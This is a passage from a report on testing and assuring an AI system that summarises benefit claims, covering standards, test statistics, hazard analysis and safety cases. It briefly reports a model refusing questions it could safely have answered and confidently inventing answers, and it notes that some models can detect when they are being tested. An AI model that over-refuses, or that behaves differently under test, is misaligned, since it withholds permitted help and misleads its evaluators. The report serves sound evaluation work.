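The report suggests surrounding the AI with conventional parts that engineers can analyse, such as the benefits office's checker. This is good advice, but the checker would detect only documents that the summary failed to mention. If the summary listed a consultant's letter of 3 May but left out the sentence saying that the claimant cannot work, the checker would let it through. It would also miss a page that the scanner had dropped, because that page would not be on its list.

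ISO and IEC are writing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which Portail Qualité listed as under development in July 2026. The European draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in May. For now, the standards bodies offer ways to limit what a model can do and to organise evidence about it, but they offer no accepted failure rate for a language model that summarises claims.

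### The health service's two standards

England's National Health Service (NHS) has rules that fit the benefits office's problem better, although they do not apply to benefits. DCB0129 covers the manufacturer of a health IT system, and DCB0160 covers the hospital or practice that uses it. Both are mandatory within their field, and both require a clinical safety officer to approve the safety documents. The officer must be a registered clinician trained in risk management.

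Each organisation also keeps a hazard log, a running list of what could harm patients. For each hazard, the organisation records the causes, the possible harm, the safeguards, the risk before and after those safeguards, and the person responsible.

In a benefits version, the supplier's log might include "summary omits a medical letter that would change the decision", with long files and poor handwriting as the causes and "the caseworker reads the file" as the safeguard. The supplier would pass this to the office, which would have to consider whether its caseworkers do read the file. An experienced caseworker in the safety officer's role would know that caseworkers have only four minutes per file and don't read it. The office would therefore find out that the safeguard doesn't work before a claimant was harmed.

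This division of work is the main strength of the two standards, since the supplier knows the model and the office knows the working conditions. Neither standard sets a maximum omission rate, so both still depend on judgement, and a safety officer under pressure could rate the hazard too low. In its 2025 guidance, NHS England told health organisations to apply both standards to AI tools that draft notes from medical consultations. These tools can leave out decisive facts, much as the summariser can.

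| Standard | Would it catch the omitted letter? |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only if the supplier neglected a requirement or its own procedures |
| ISO/IEC 42005 and 5338, NIST framework | Perhaps, if the supplier follows them carefully |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Only if the contract turns it into a measured target |
| EN 18286 | Only if the provider validates the summaries for deciding claims |
| MIL-STD-882E | Probably, if analysts list omission as a hazard |
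| IEC 61508 | No; it could show that an automatic checker is too weak |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Probably, if the safety officers know how people do the work |

The standards likely to catch the fault do not cover a benefits office, and the certificate its supplier is most likely to offer is a poor guide to whether the fault is present. The office can fix this by requiring in its contract a hazard log, a named benefits specialist to approve the log, and a test on unseen claims.

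### The UK's plan for an assurance profession

Many agencies lack the staff to run such a test and would have to hire an outside firm. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which it valued at £1.01 billion in 2024. It estimated that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI came down. Independent firms were still a relatively small part of the market. Anybody can offer to assess AI, so an agency has no simple way to tell a good firm from a bad one.

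The roadmap proposed building a profession of assessors. The government would bring together a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and then a framework of the skills assessors need, which could later support certification or registration of individuals. The consortium would also work on what information companies should give assessors, who can't test a system properly without access to it. A separate £11 million fund would pay for new assurance methods.

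Certifying assessors before standardizing their methods makes sense while the technical standards are unfinished. But a certified assessor would still have to decide how to measure whether a summary is good, and two competent assessors could choose different measures and reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

The government launched the consortium with BCS, the professional body for computing, in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap (Computer Weekly, *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, 2026). The government website now labels the roadmap as published under the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, so the later steps in the plan depend on whether the new government keeps it.

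## What test results can show

Accuracy, or correctness, is how often a system's output matches an answer the tester accepts as right. Stability is how often the system gives the same output when the tester reruns the same input or changes the settings in a way that should not matter. A tester can also check whether a conclusion drawn from many outputs is robust, meaning it holds despite errors and changes in individual outputs.

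If the benefits office's model always skips the last page of a file, its summaries are consistent but wrong. If it recommends "pay" on Monday and "refer" on Tuesday for the same file, at least one recommendation is wrong, even if its average accuracy is the same on both days. The office's annual report might correctly list missing paperwork as the most common reason for refusals even if hundreds of summaries contain mistakes.

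### An experiment with parliamentary questions

Yorke's *Beyond accuracy* (2026) examined all three properties in one experiment. Yorke had GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, assign one of 21 policy topics to each of 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers between 1997 and 2008. Human coders from the Comparative Agendas Project had already labelled the questions, and Yorke measured accuracy as agreement with their labels.

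Yorke compared eight configurations that a sensible team might have chosen. The default gave the model full descriptions of the topics and six worked examples. Others left out the examples, asked the model to reason before answering, or told it which historical period the questions came from.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy across the eight configurations | 68.2% to 70.3% |
| Questions whose label depended on the configuration | 24.3% |
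| Questions whose label changed in five unchanged runs of the default | 5.42% |
| Default's accuracy before and after dropping disputed questions | 69.6% and 79.0% |
| Outputs that one rule would send for human review | 0.9% to 41.0% |

The choice of configuration changed the label of about one question in four, because the configurations made many of their mistakes on different questions. A team that looked only at the accuracy scores would think the choice hardly mattered, since none of the differences was statistically significant. The benefits office could face the same problem if it tried two versions of its instructions and each produced 800 faulty summaries a year. If 400 files had faulty summaries under both versions, the choice of version would determine whether another 800 claimants got a good summary or a bad one.

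Some of the variation was due to chance. Yorke ran the default five times without changing anything, at the setting that should make the model least random, and 65 questions still changed label at least once. On average, two runs disagreed on 2.78 per cent of labels.

Agreement between configurations did not prove that a label was correct either. All eight gave the same label to 908 questions, but 191 of those labels differed from the human coders' labels. The configurations all used the same model, so they could easily share its mistakes. The coders may also have been wrong, or a question may have had two reasonable labels. For example, when an MP asked in 2006 about a women's refuge in financial crisis, the coders and five configurations chose "Law and Crime", while the other three chose "Social Welfare".

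When Yorke kept only the 908 undisputed questions, the default's accuracy rose by more than nine points, although no labels had changed. It had been right on only about 40 per cent of the 291 questions left out. A supplier could raise its system's score on a benefits test in the same way by excluding "ambiguous" files, which would probably include the longest medical histories. A reviewer should ask how many cases the supplier excluded and how the system scored on them.

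The review rule sent an output to a person if the model's confidence score was below 0.99. Under the default, it flagged 36 per cent of outputs, and accuracy among the rest was 83.6 per cent. When the model reasoned step by step, the rule flagged 0.9 per cent, and accuracy among the rest was 68.7 per cent, almost the same as without the rule. Part of the drop in flagged outputs may come from Yorke's method, which could pick up a score from the reasoning instead of the final answer. But *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a different language model, also found that the confidence score did not separate right answers from wrong ones.

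The broad conclusion about what MPs asked was fairly robust. The same five topics were the most common under every configuration, although the top two swapped places under three of them. Narrower conclusions were less reliable. The eight configurations gave 480 labels to 60 questions about public lands, and 440 of these differed from the coders' labels. An official who used them to measure interest in that subject would have greatly underestimated it.

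A smaller British test, reported in PublicTechnology's *Government reveals AI vs human tests for policy reports but who won* (2025), compared the conclusions of an AI-led evidence review with those of a human-only one. Each review reached three conclusions, two of which were similar. With only one review of each kind, nobody can say how much of the difference came from the AI, because two human teams might also have differed.

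Yorke's percentages apply to one task and one older model, and a newer model might do better on any of the checks. The sample deliberately included extra questions on rare topics, so accuracy on the ordinary mix could differ. The repeated runs took place in September 2026, about five months after the main experiment, and used a general model name that the supplier can redirect to a newer version. Differences between the two sets of runs may therefore reflect a change in the model. This doesn't affect the 24.3 per cent figure, because the eight configurations all ran in April, but the figure does include some chance variation. Yorke lost the raw outputs when a cloud environment was deleted, and kept labels and scores for only eight of the original 17 configurations.

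The experiment did not cover summaries, so the benefits office can't use the experiment's error rates. The office can still copy the checks by running the same 200 files five times and counting how many recommendations change.

### What official documents ask testers to report

In the second part of the study, Yorke analysed 37 official documents, 19 from the UK and 18 from EU bodies, to see whether they called for such checks. Both sets of documents call for organisations to test AI before use, monitor it and retest it after changes. They mostly leave the choice of measures and pass marks to each organisation.

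A guide by several national audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times, and the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently. Neither specifies how to measure agreement between runs or how much disagreement is too much. Yorke found no passage that specifically addressed how dropping disputed cases raises accuracy. The British template for public transparency records lets departments leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf products, so readers may not know which model the tests covered.

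These findings concern what the documents contain, and agencies may do more or less in practice. An AI tool helped sort the passages. Yorke checked every entry but reported no comparison with a second human coder. The EU sample also leaves out national guidance from member states.

Yorke proposes a short assurance record to fill the gaps. For the benefits office, it would state:

- what the office uses the summaries for, and why errors and changes matter
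- the model version and configuration tested
- which claims the testers used and which they excluded
- how many individual outputs changed between runs, and which errors every configuration shared
- the rule for sending cases to a person, who is responsible for the assessment, and what would trigger action
- anything that nobody tested.

Nobody has yet tested whether the record improves decisions. It would take little work to produce, though, and a reviewer who received only an average score could use the list to ask for the missing information.

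### How much 300 clean tests prove

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because a test covers only a sample of claims. Suppose the benefits office does not yet know that its summariser leaves something out of 0.8 per cent of files. It defines a serious error as omitting a document that bears on the claim, tests 300 closed claims, and finds no serious errors. It can work out how high the true rate might still be:

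1. If the true error rate is *p*, one claim has a chance of 1 − *p* of coming out clean.
2. The chance that all *n* claims come out clean is *(1 − p)ⁿ*.
3. The office solves *(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05* to find the rate at which a clean test would happen only one time in 20. This rate is the 95 per cent upper bound.
4. For 300 claims, the answer is about 1 per cent, or 1,000 claims a year.

Dividing three by the number of clean tests gives a quick approximation of the bound. A system with a true rate above the bound would pass every test less than one time in 20. This does not mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is below the bound.

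| Clean tests | 95% upper bound | Possible serious errors in 100,000 claims | Chance that the office's summariser would get this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 3,000 | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 | 0.03% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | Practically nil |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives 299 error-free tests as the exact minimum for a 1 per cent limit on the error rate. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives about 2,995 for a 0.1 per cent limit. The lower limit needs ten times as many tests because a rare error can easily fail to appear in a small sample.

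Kaur also shows that a clean test does little to distinguish between very low error rates. A run of 520 clean results is about 14 times as likely with an error rate of 0.5 per cent as with a rate of 1 per cent, but only 1.3 times as likely with a rate of 0.05 per cent as with 0.1 per cent. A clean test of that size would help the benefits office distinguish 500 errors a year from 1,000, but would hardly help it distinguish 50 from 100.

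If the testers find errors, they need a larger sample to support the same claim. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control programs in simulation, calculates that showing a failure rate below 5 per cent with 90 per cent confidence takes 45 trials if none fail, 77 if one fails, or 105 if two fail. By the same method, the benefits office would need 473 tests instead of 299 to support its 1 per cent limit if one summary is faulty, and 628 if two are.

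A contract's wording therefore affects which systems pass. If it requires 99.5 per cent of summaries to be complete in a test of 1,000 claims, it allows up to five faults. The office's summariser would average eight, but would pass about one time in five by luck. A contract that required 95 per cent confidence in a true fault rate below 0.5 per cent would allow only one fault in 1,000, but a good system with a true rate of 0.2 per cent would then fail about six times in ten. Testing several thousand claims would make bad systems less likely to pass and good ones less likely to fail.

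### What the arithmetic assumes

The calculation assumes that each test claim is drawn independently from the claims the office will receive. If the 300 claims consist of 60 groups of five near-identical files, such as form letters from the same clinic, they may provide only as much information as 60 independent claims. The upper bound would then be nearly 5 per cent. Running one claim five times measures stability, but the five runs still count as one claim in the sample.

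The sample must also resemble live work. Closed claims from last year may contain fewer phone photographs of letters than this year's, and a tester who picks tidy files will leave out the difficult ones. The Australian Government's *Reliability and safety* guidance warns agencies that limited or skewed test data may fail to reveal problems. The office should draw claims at random from recent months, including claims that people withdrew or appealed.

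Markers must also recognise errors. If they notice only four omissions in five, 300 clean results support an upper bound of about 1.25 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Markers who read only the summary would notice far fewer, because nothing in it shows that a letter has been left out. They need to read the whole file first and list what matters, which could take half an hour per claim. Checking 3,000 claims would then take 1,500 hours, or most of a year for one person.

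A second language model could mark the files faster, but it might overlook the same documents as the first. AI Verify Foundation (2025), reporting on a pilot of AI testing in Singapore, advised using language models as judges "with skill and caution". The office could have people mark 300 of the 3,000 files, chosen at random, and compare their results with the model's. If the model missed several omissions that the people found, the office could not rely on its marking of the other 2,700.

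### Groups of claimants

The error rate in one group can be high even when the overall bound is low. In the earlier example, disabled people made 10,000 of the 100,000 claims, and the summariser omitted something from 5 per cent of their files. A random sample of 300 would include about 30 of those files. The chance of finding no fault in those 30 is about 21 per cent, and finding none would show only that the error rate for disabled people's files was probably below 9.5 per cent, or 950 people a year.

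The office needs 299 clean tests from disabled claimants to show a rate below 1 per cent for that group alone. It needs 2,990 for the same assurance about each of ten groups that don't overlap. But with ten separate bounds at 95 per cent confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 40 per cent. For 95 per cent confidence in all ten together, the office would need about 528 clean tests per group, or 5,280 in all.

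Measuring results for a small group by random sampling requires an especially large sample. If 2 per cent of claimants write in a language other than English, the office would have to draw about 15,000 claims to get 299 from that group. It can instead select extra claims from the group, as Yorke did for rare topics, and adjust for the group's larger share of the sample when it calculates the overall rate.

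The office cannot do this for every combination of disability, language, age and type of benefit. It should choose the groups before testing, starting with those for whom an omission is most likely or would do the most harm. Its report should name the groups for which the sample was too small.

### Testing until the result looks good

When testers extend a test after a bad result, the bound on the error rate no longer holds with the stated confidence. Suppose a supplier's summariser has a true error rate of 1 per cent, and the benefits office wants a system that bad to have only a 5 per cent chance of passing. The supplier tests 299 claims, finds one error and continues to 473. If it finds a second error, it continues to 628. Each total would keep the chance to 5 per cent if the test had been planned at that size, but the chance of passing at one of the three points is about 9 per cent. More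 extensions would raise it further.

The simplest remedy is to fix the sample size in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative for developers who want to check results during testing. Its bound remains valid however often they check it, so they can stop testing as soon as the bound falls below a chosen limit.

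Their method bounds the probability that the next case will fail in a way testers have not yet seen. The older Good-Turing estimator estimates the same probability by dividing the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of tests. If tests on 1,000 claims reveal four summaries with dropped pages, two with misread handwriting, one with a misread foreign date and one that mixes up two doctors, the last two types have each appeared once. The estimate is two in 1,000, so about 200 of the next 100,000 claims would fail in a way the tests had not revealed.

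This is useful because a team can write a fix only for a failure it knows about. Li and colleagues tested their procedure on records of coding agents at work, where it gave tighter bounds than simpler methods. They also extended it to handle test cases that differ from live ones in a known way and automated graders that make mistakes. The result still depends on how testers decide whether a failure is new. A team that files every omission under "missing information" will see few new types and may stop testing too early.

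### When 80 per cent is enough

The British testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, gives an example of a pass mark. Yorke reports it as requiring reviewers to find more than 80 per cent of sampled outputs acceptable. By that standard, the benefits office could produce almost 20,000 unacceptable summaries a year and still pass, 25 times as many as it produces now.

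An 80 per cent mark is reasonable where users can spot a bad output, discard it easily and do the work another way. If a tool suggests headings for an internal report and one in five is poor, the writer deletes the poor ones and still saves time. The mark may also be enough to decide whether an early prototype deserves more work. It is far too low where users can't see the error or somebody else suffers from it, such as when a summary leaves out a medical letter.

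The framework says that the rigour of testing should be proportional to the possible harm, so departments should not treat 80 per cent as a general standard. A busy team may still copy the number because it appears in an official document, so a reviewer should ask any team that kept it why it suits that particular use.

The word "acceptable" also needs a definition. Without one, reviewers might accept a fluent summary that leaves out a letter it should cover, and reject a complete one that is badly written. A score of 80 per cent on a small sample also doesn't prove that the true rate is 80 per cent. If reviewers accept 41 outputs out of 50, the score is 82 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 71 per cent.

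An average pass mark also treats all errors alike. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* avoids this by setting a separate limit for each kind of critical error, such as a wrong amount, currency or date. The benefits office could tolerate clumsy wording in 10 per cent of summaries, omissions in 0.5 per cent, and another person's medical records in fewer than 0.1 per cent. Each test claim can be checked for all three errors, so separate limits do not multiply the sample size as separate groups of claimants do. The strictest limit determines the minimum sample, here about 3,000 claims.

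Many teams will claim that people correct the model's errors, and a reviewer should separate what the team measured from what it assumed. Suppose a system decides seven cases in ten with 98 per cent accuracy and refers the other three to staff, whom the team assumes to be right 99 per cent of the time. Combined accuracy is 98.3 per cent, but it falls to 95.6 per cent if staff are right only 90 per cent of the time. *READY or Not* (2026), which tests AI agents for business use, makes a similar calculation and attaches no statistical confidence to the assumed success rate of human review. Finding out whether caseworkers catch errors requires a separate test.

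### Keeping test claims from the supplier

American contract rules keep an agency's test data from the supplier, which could otherwise tune its system to that data. For example, it might test 20 configurations on the same 300 claims and choose the best. Some of that configuration's advantage would be luck, so its score would probably drop on new claims.

The benefits office can prevent this by dividing its closed claims at random into a development set and a held-out set. The supplier uses the development set to adjust the instructions, settings and referral rules. The office withholds the held-out set until the supplier has finished. *READY or Not* likewise chooses its thresholds on development data and freezes them before the final test on 375 separate cases.

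A held-out set becomes less reliable with reuse. If the summariser fails and the office explains which files caused the failure, the supplier can fix how the system handles those files, and a second test on the same set will overstate its performance. The office can limit this by reporting only the score and the general types of error, but it will need fresh claims for any retest used to decide on approval, so it should set aside enough for two or three rounds at the start.

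An office rarely has suitable test claims ready to use. AI Verify Foundation reported from the Singapore pilot that "no one has the 'right' test dataset to hand", and that people and AI had to create realistic and unusual cases. Invented files are useful for testing rare situations, such as a claimant with two doctors of the same name, but the office should report their results separately, because a sample of mostly unusual cases can't show how often the summariser fails in ordinary work.

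Secrecy is also hard to maintain when the model runs on the supplier's computers, because the office has to send its claims there for the test. The office can remove names, forbid the supplier by contract to keep or study the files, and avoid marking them as a test, since some models can detect that they are being tested. It also needs a lawful basis for sending medical files.

### Testing without seeing inside the model

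The benefits office can run most of the tests described so far by submitting files and reading the results, even if the supplier keeps its model's workings secret. The auditors in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* used only the interface that a supplier offers to app developers. They found that the model confidently invented answers where it should have been cautious, and refused questions it could safely have answered.

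An audit should cover the configuration people actually use. A supplier's published score may come from a larger version of the model, different instructions, or clean digital text rather than scanned pages. A government office should test the version it is buying, with its own scanner and instructions.

It can also make controlled changes to a file and see what happens to the summary:

- Changing the claimant's name, or the order of the documents, should not alter the recommendation.
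- Removing the consultant's letter that says the claimant cannot work should change the summary. If it doesn't, the model was probably ignoring the letter.
- Adding a second letter that contradicts the first should make the summary mention the conflict.

These checks take less work than marking every file by hand, because testers do not need to know the ideal summary. Testers still have to run each version several times, because a recommendation that changes by chance could be mistaken for an effect of the new name.

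AI Verify Foundation warns that testing outputs alone may not be enough. The office can often inspect intermediate steps too, even when the model is closed. For example, it could save the scanner's text and compare it with the paper file. If the consultant's sentence is missing from the scanned text, switching to a different language model will not help.

Such tests have limits that testing more claims wouldn't remove. The office might find that summaries of handwritten files are often wrong but not learn whether the model's training or its instructions caused the errors. It can't search the training data for copies of the test claims. It also can't tell from outputs alone whether the supplier has replaced the model, because results vary between runs even when the model stays the same.

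The supplier can solve that last problem by offering a dated version and promising not to change it without notice. *AI auditing tool*, which the UK's National Audit Office produced with five other countries' audit offices, includes change control among the subjects auditors should examine. If the supplier won't do this, the office can rerun the same 200 files every week and compare the number of recommendations that change with the number that changed when the system had stayed the same. A sudden rise would be a reason to stop relying on the original test until the supplier explained the cause.

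## Hazard analysis and safety cases

Hazard analysis is an organised search for what could go wrong. It should come before anyone chooses a test, because a test reveals only the faults its designers thought to look for. The benefits office could check 3,000 claims for missing documents and still not know what happens when the law changes in April. Severity matrices and integrity levels can't replace hazard analysis, because they apply only to hazards somebody has already listed. A safety case then sets out why the office believes it has a hazard under control.

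### Finding the hazards

In failure modes and effects analysis, analysts work out how each component could fail and what would follow. At the benefits office, they would probably find the scanner that drops pages. The method is weaker where every component works and the process still does harm, as in Robodebt, where the program averaged incomes exactly as specified.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, looks at how people and machines control one another. It has four steps:

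1. Define the losses and hazards. The office wants to prevent an eligible person from losing income and a stranger from seeing someone's medical records. A hazard is a state of the process that can lead to such a loss, such as a decision that rests on an incomplete file, another person's records or a repealed rule.
2. Map who instructs whom, and what information comes back. Policy staff write the model's instructions, managers set targets for caseworkers, the model sends them summaries, and caseworkers tell the payment system what to pay. If the map shows that appeal results go only to the lawyers, the policy staff who could correct a misread rule may never hear about it.
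3. Ask how each action could be unsafe. Analysts consider whether it could be absent when needed, harmful when taken, badly timed, or too short or too long.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about.

The third step might produce this table:

| Action | What makes it unsafe | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker opens the original documents | Absent when needed | She decides from a summary that leaves out a medical letter | Omitted medical evidence |
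| Caseworker refuses a claim | Harmful when taken | She relies on a letter about somebody else | Wrong claimant |
| Policy staff update the model's instructions | Badly timed | They do it three weeks after a new rule takes effect | Outdated rules |
| Manager sets a target of four minutes per claim | Lasts too long | A target meant for a one-month backlog stays in force all year | Overloaded caseworkers |

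In the fourth step, the analysts find several ways a medical letter could be left out of the summary. The scanner may drop it, the model may omit it, or it may arrive after the model has written the summary. The summary looks complete in each case, so nothing prompts the caseworker to open the file.

Records get mixed up when two claimants share a name and date of birth, or when a clerk forgets the sheet that separates two people's papers. A test on files that clerks have already sorted would miss these errors, so the office needs to scan some deliberately mixed-up batches.

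Outdated rules are just as hard to catch with an ordinary accuracy test, because the test uses last year's claims, whose correct answers follow last year's rules. The office decides about 1,900 claims a week, so a three-week delay in updating the model's instructions would put about 5,800 claims through under the old rule. If the change affects one claimant in 50, the model would make about 115 wrong recommendations while following its instructions. The remedy is to hold the affected claims until policy staff have updated the instructions.

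Overload makes the other problems worse because the office relies on the caseworker to spot a missing letter, another person's records or an outdated rule, all within four minutes per claim. At that pace, 100,000 claims take about 6,700 hours a year. If reading a file properly takes 12 minutes, the office needs 20,000 hours.

STPA doesn't show how likely any of this is, and it depends on analysts who know how caseworkers really do the work.

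### A safety case for omitted medical evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes facts. The argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports the claim.

Suppose the office applies its limit of 200 lost payments a year to omitted medical evidence. Its top claim is that the process stays within that limit, and three smaller claims support it:

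| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A. The model omits medical evidence from no more than 1,200 summaries a year | 24 omissions in a random sample of 3,000 held-out claims, with a 95% upper bound of about 1,130 a year |
| B. Caseworkers notice at least five omissions in six | The manual tells caseworkers to check the file, and a caseworker signs every decision |
| C. Every page the claimant sent is in the file when the model reads it | A counter stops the scanner if the number of images differs from the number of sheets |

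If all three claims are true, caseworkers miss at most one-sixth of 1,200 omissions, or 200. Even if every missed omission costs somebody a payment, the office stays within its limit.

Claim B is the weakest part of the safety case. A manual sets out what caseworkers should do, but a signature doesn't prove that they did it. Suppose a reviewer asks for the computer logs and finds that caseworkers open the original documents in one claim out of ten. They can't notice a missing letter without opening the file, so they would miss about nine omissions in ten. The model omits something from about 800 files a year, so roughly 720 people would lose a payment. The top claim would then be false, and further testing of the model would not change that.

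### Assurance 2.0

The reviewer's objection is a defeater, a reason to doubt a claim or the support for it. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes that people who write safety cases search systematically for defeaters and record how they dealt with each one. A rebutting defeater is evidence that contradicts a claim, like the computer logs. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is inadequate, like the observation that caseworkers can sign without reading. Some researchers divide undercutting defeaters further. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) uses "undermining" for doubts about the evidence and "undercutting" only for flaws in the reasoning.

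Bloomfield and Rushby also want the smaller claims to guarantee the larger one wherever possible, so that "doubts have nowhere to hide". This is why the benefits case needs claim C. Claims A and B don't cover a page that the scanner drops, which neither the model nor a caseworker who opens the scanned file would see. Claim C also has a defeater, because a letter that arrives after the model has written the summary goes unread. The office would have to run the model again whenever a new document comes in.

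Evidence must also distinguish a true claim from a false one. Let *p* be the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and *q* the chance if it is false. One measure of the evidence's weight is *(p − q) / (p + q)*. Caseworkers sign every decision whether or not they notice omissions, so for a signature *p* and *q* are both 1 and the weight is zero. Suppose the office instead plants omissions and counts how many the caseworkers find. If a good team would pass that test 80 per cent of the time and a poor team 5 per cent, the weight is 0.88. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend putting numbers on these chances, but even a rough estimate would show that the signature is worthless as evidence.

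Confidence in a safety case depends mostly on its weakest claim. If a reviewer is 99 per cent sure of claims A and C but only 60 per cent sure of B, and the three are independent, she should be about 59 per cent sure that all three are true. Raising her confidence in A to 99.9 per cent barely changes that figure, while raising her confidence in B to 90 per cent brings it to about 88 per cent.

The office therefore works on B. It plants 200 omissions in closed claims and mixes those claims into ordinary work. At four minutes per claim, caseworkers notice 120 of the omissions. At that rate, about 320 people a year would go without a payment, well over the limit. The office then allows 12 minutes for claims with medical evidence, and caseworkers notice 180 of 200 omissions. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably at least 86 per cent, just above five in six. If a quarter of all claims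 contain medical evidence, the extra time comes to about 3,300 hours a year, or roughly two more caseworkers.

Some doubt remains because caseworkers may take more care when they suspect a test. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that no safety case removes all doubt. They ask people to identify and examine each remaining doubt and make a conscious decision about it.

### Templates for AI systems

Engineers traditionally write each safety case from scratch. In a January 2026 paper, Lee and colleagues argue that this is too slow for AI systems, which change often and whose owners may never have written a safety case. They reviewed 112 studies and found recurring gaps. Authors claimed that a system was no worse than an alternative without establishing how safe the alternative was, or cited tests without explaining how recent or independent they were. At most about a tenth of the studies linked their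 claims to monitoring after launch.

The templates require an author to state any comparison or threshold, the quality of the evidence, and the changes that would require the claim to be checked again. Four patterns cover common problems: risks that emerge only during testing, tasks with no known right answer, systems that keep changing, and decisions that depend on numerical limits. The benefits office could use the pattern for systems that keep changing when its supplier replaces the model. It would claim that the summariser is still acceptably safe after the update, compare the new version with the old, and record who approved the change.

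A template can also make a poor argument look sound. A supplier with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might use one type in the collection to argue that its system is safe because it follows a safety framework and no system that follows the framework poses an unacceptable risk. The certificate doesn't prove the second claim, so the supplier would need to prove it separately.

Lee and colleagues tried their approach on one government pilot, in which GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score each tender. Nobody knows the correct score for a tender, so they measured how often the two reviewers were inconsistent. In 200 synthetic cases, the rate was 2.8 per cent for a person paired with the model and 3.0 per cent for two people. They concluded that the government could safely adopt the system.

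The result is too weak to support that conclusion. If each tender was counted once, the difference was less than one tender in 200. Agreement between reviewers also doesn't prove that their scores were right. The acceptance limit was 5 per cent, so a model that made the process noticeably less consistent would have passed on that limit alone. The trial shows that people can fill in the template for a real government process, but not that doing so leads to better decisions.

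### Language models as reviewers

A safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). Reviewers who have to find the argument in so much material may end up checking only its presentation.

Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could help review assurance cases. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash four published cases, covering two driving systems, a pain-relief pump and a messaging server. Each model reviewed each case on four criteria: whether the links between claims and evidence were clear, the structure was correct, the wording was complete and unambiguous, and the argument withstood criticism. The researchers used three styles of instruction and ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews.

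One co-author then rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, coherent and useful it was. DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 1.95 with step-by-step instructions and a worked example. With bare instructions, the four models averaged between 2.92 and 3.59. The models' criticism of the arguments, which a review body would value most, was only moderately useful, with average usefulness ratings from 2.7 to 3.55 even with step-by-step instructions.

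All four models sometimes made things up. In the pump's safety case, two claims had the same label by mistake. The case gave evidence that the pump avoids giving too little medicine, but none that it avoids giving too much. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported this, but Gemini reported that both claims lacked evidence. The models also disagreed about how good the cases were, with agreement ranging from −0.16 to 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

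The study had no list of the real flaws in each case, so the ratings show how good the reviews seemed to one expert, not what share of the flaws the models found. A stronger experiment would plant known flaws and count how many the models found. Newer models may do better than these four, but they would still need the relevant evidence. A model that read the benefits case might well object that a signature is weak evidence for claim B, but it could not know what the computer logs contain unless someone provided them. Yu and colleagues conclude that models can assist human reviewers but not replace them.

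### The Nimrod Review

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet for the Ministry of Defence in the years before the accident. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, examined that safety case in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

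The Nimrod Review concluded that fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct, and that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft. But the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems handed over its work with about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without reading the reports.

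Leveson has similarly criticized safety cases in general, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and they usually find some. The benefits office could truthfully cite its manual, its training course and 100,000 signatures in support of claim B. Only somebody trying to disprove the claim would think to ask for the logs. Leveson argues that analysts should set out to show that a system is unsafe.

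Bloomfield and Rushby also take confirmation bias seriously, but they would rather change how people write safety cases than abandon them. Outside reviewers are a good defence, but they usually review only occasionally, and mostly near the end. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest having a separate team write a counter-case, an argument that the system is not safe. That team has the easier job, because a single strong defeater is enough. At the benefits office, two experienced caseworkers and a welfare rights adviser might need only a few days to find the four-minute problem. A counter-case can waste time on irrelevant objections, and in 2020 its usefulness still needed testing.

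Formal independence achieves little, as QinetiQ's role shows. The challengers need access to records and time to read them, and someone has to answer their objections. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) offers a standard form for recording each objection, or "defeater", based on 16 criteria drawn from 46 papers. The form covers who raised the objection, which version of the system it concerns, how serious it is, the response and the remaining risk. The researchers applied the form to two case studies but have not yet tested it with users.

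Such records matter because people can manipulate the process to create false confidence. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score for the number of defeaters, or doubts about the case, resolved out of the total found. A supplier could list and resolve 39 trivial doubts about fonts and file names, leave the logs unexplained, and still report 39 out of 40, so a reviewer should read the doubt that remains.

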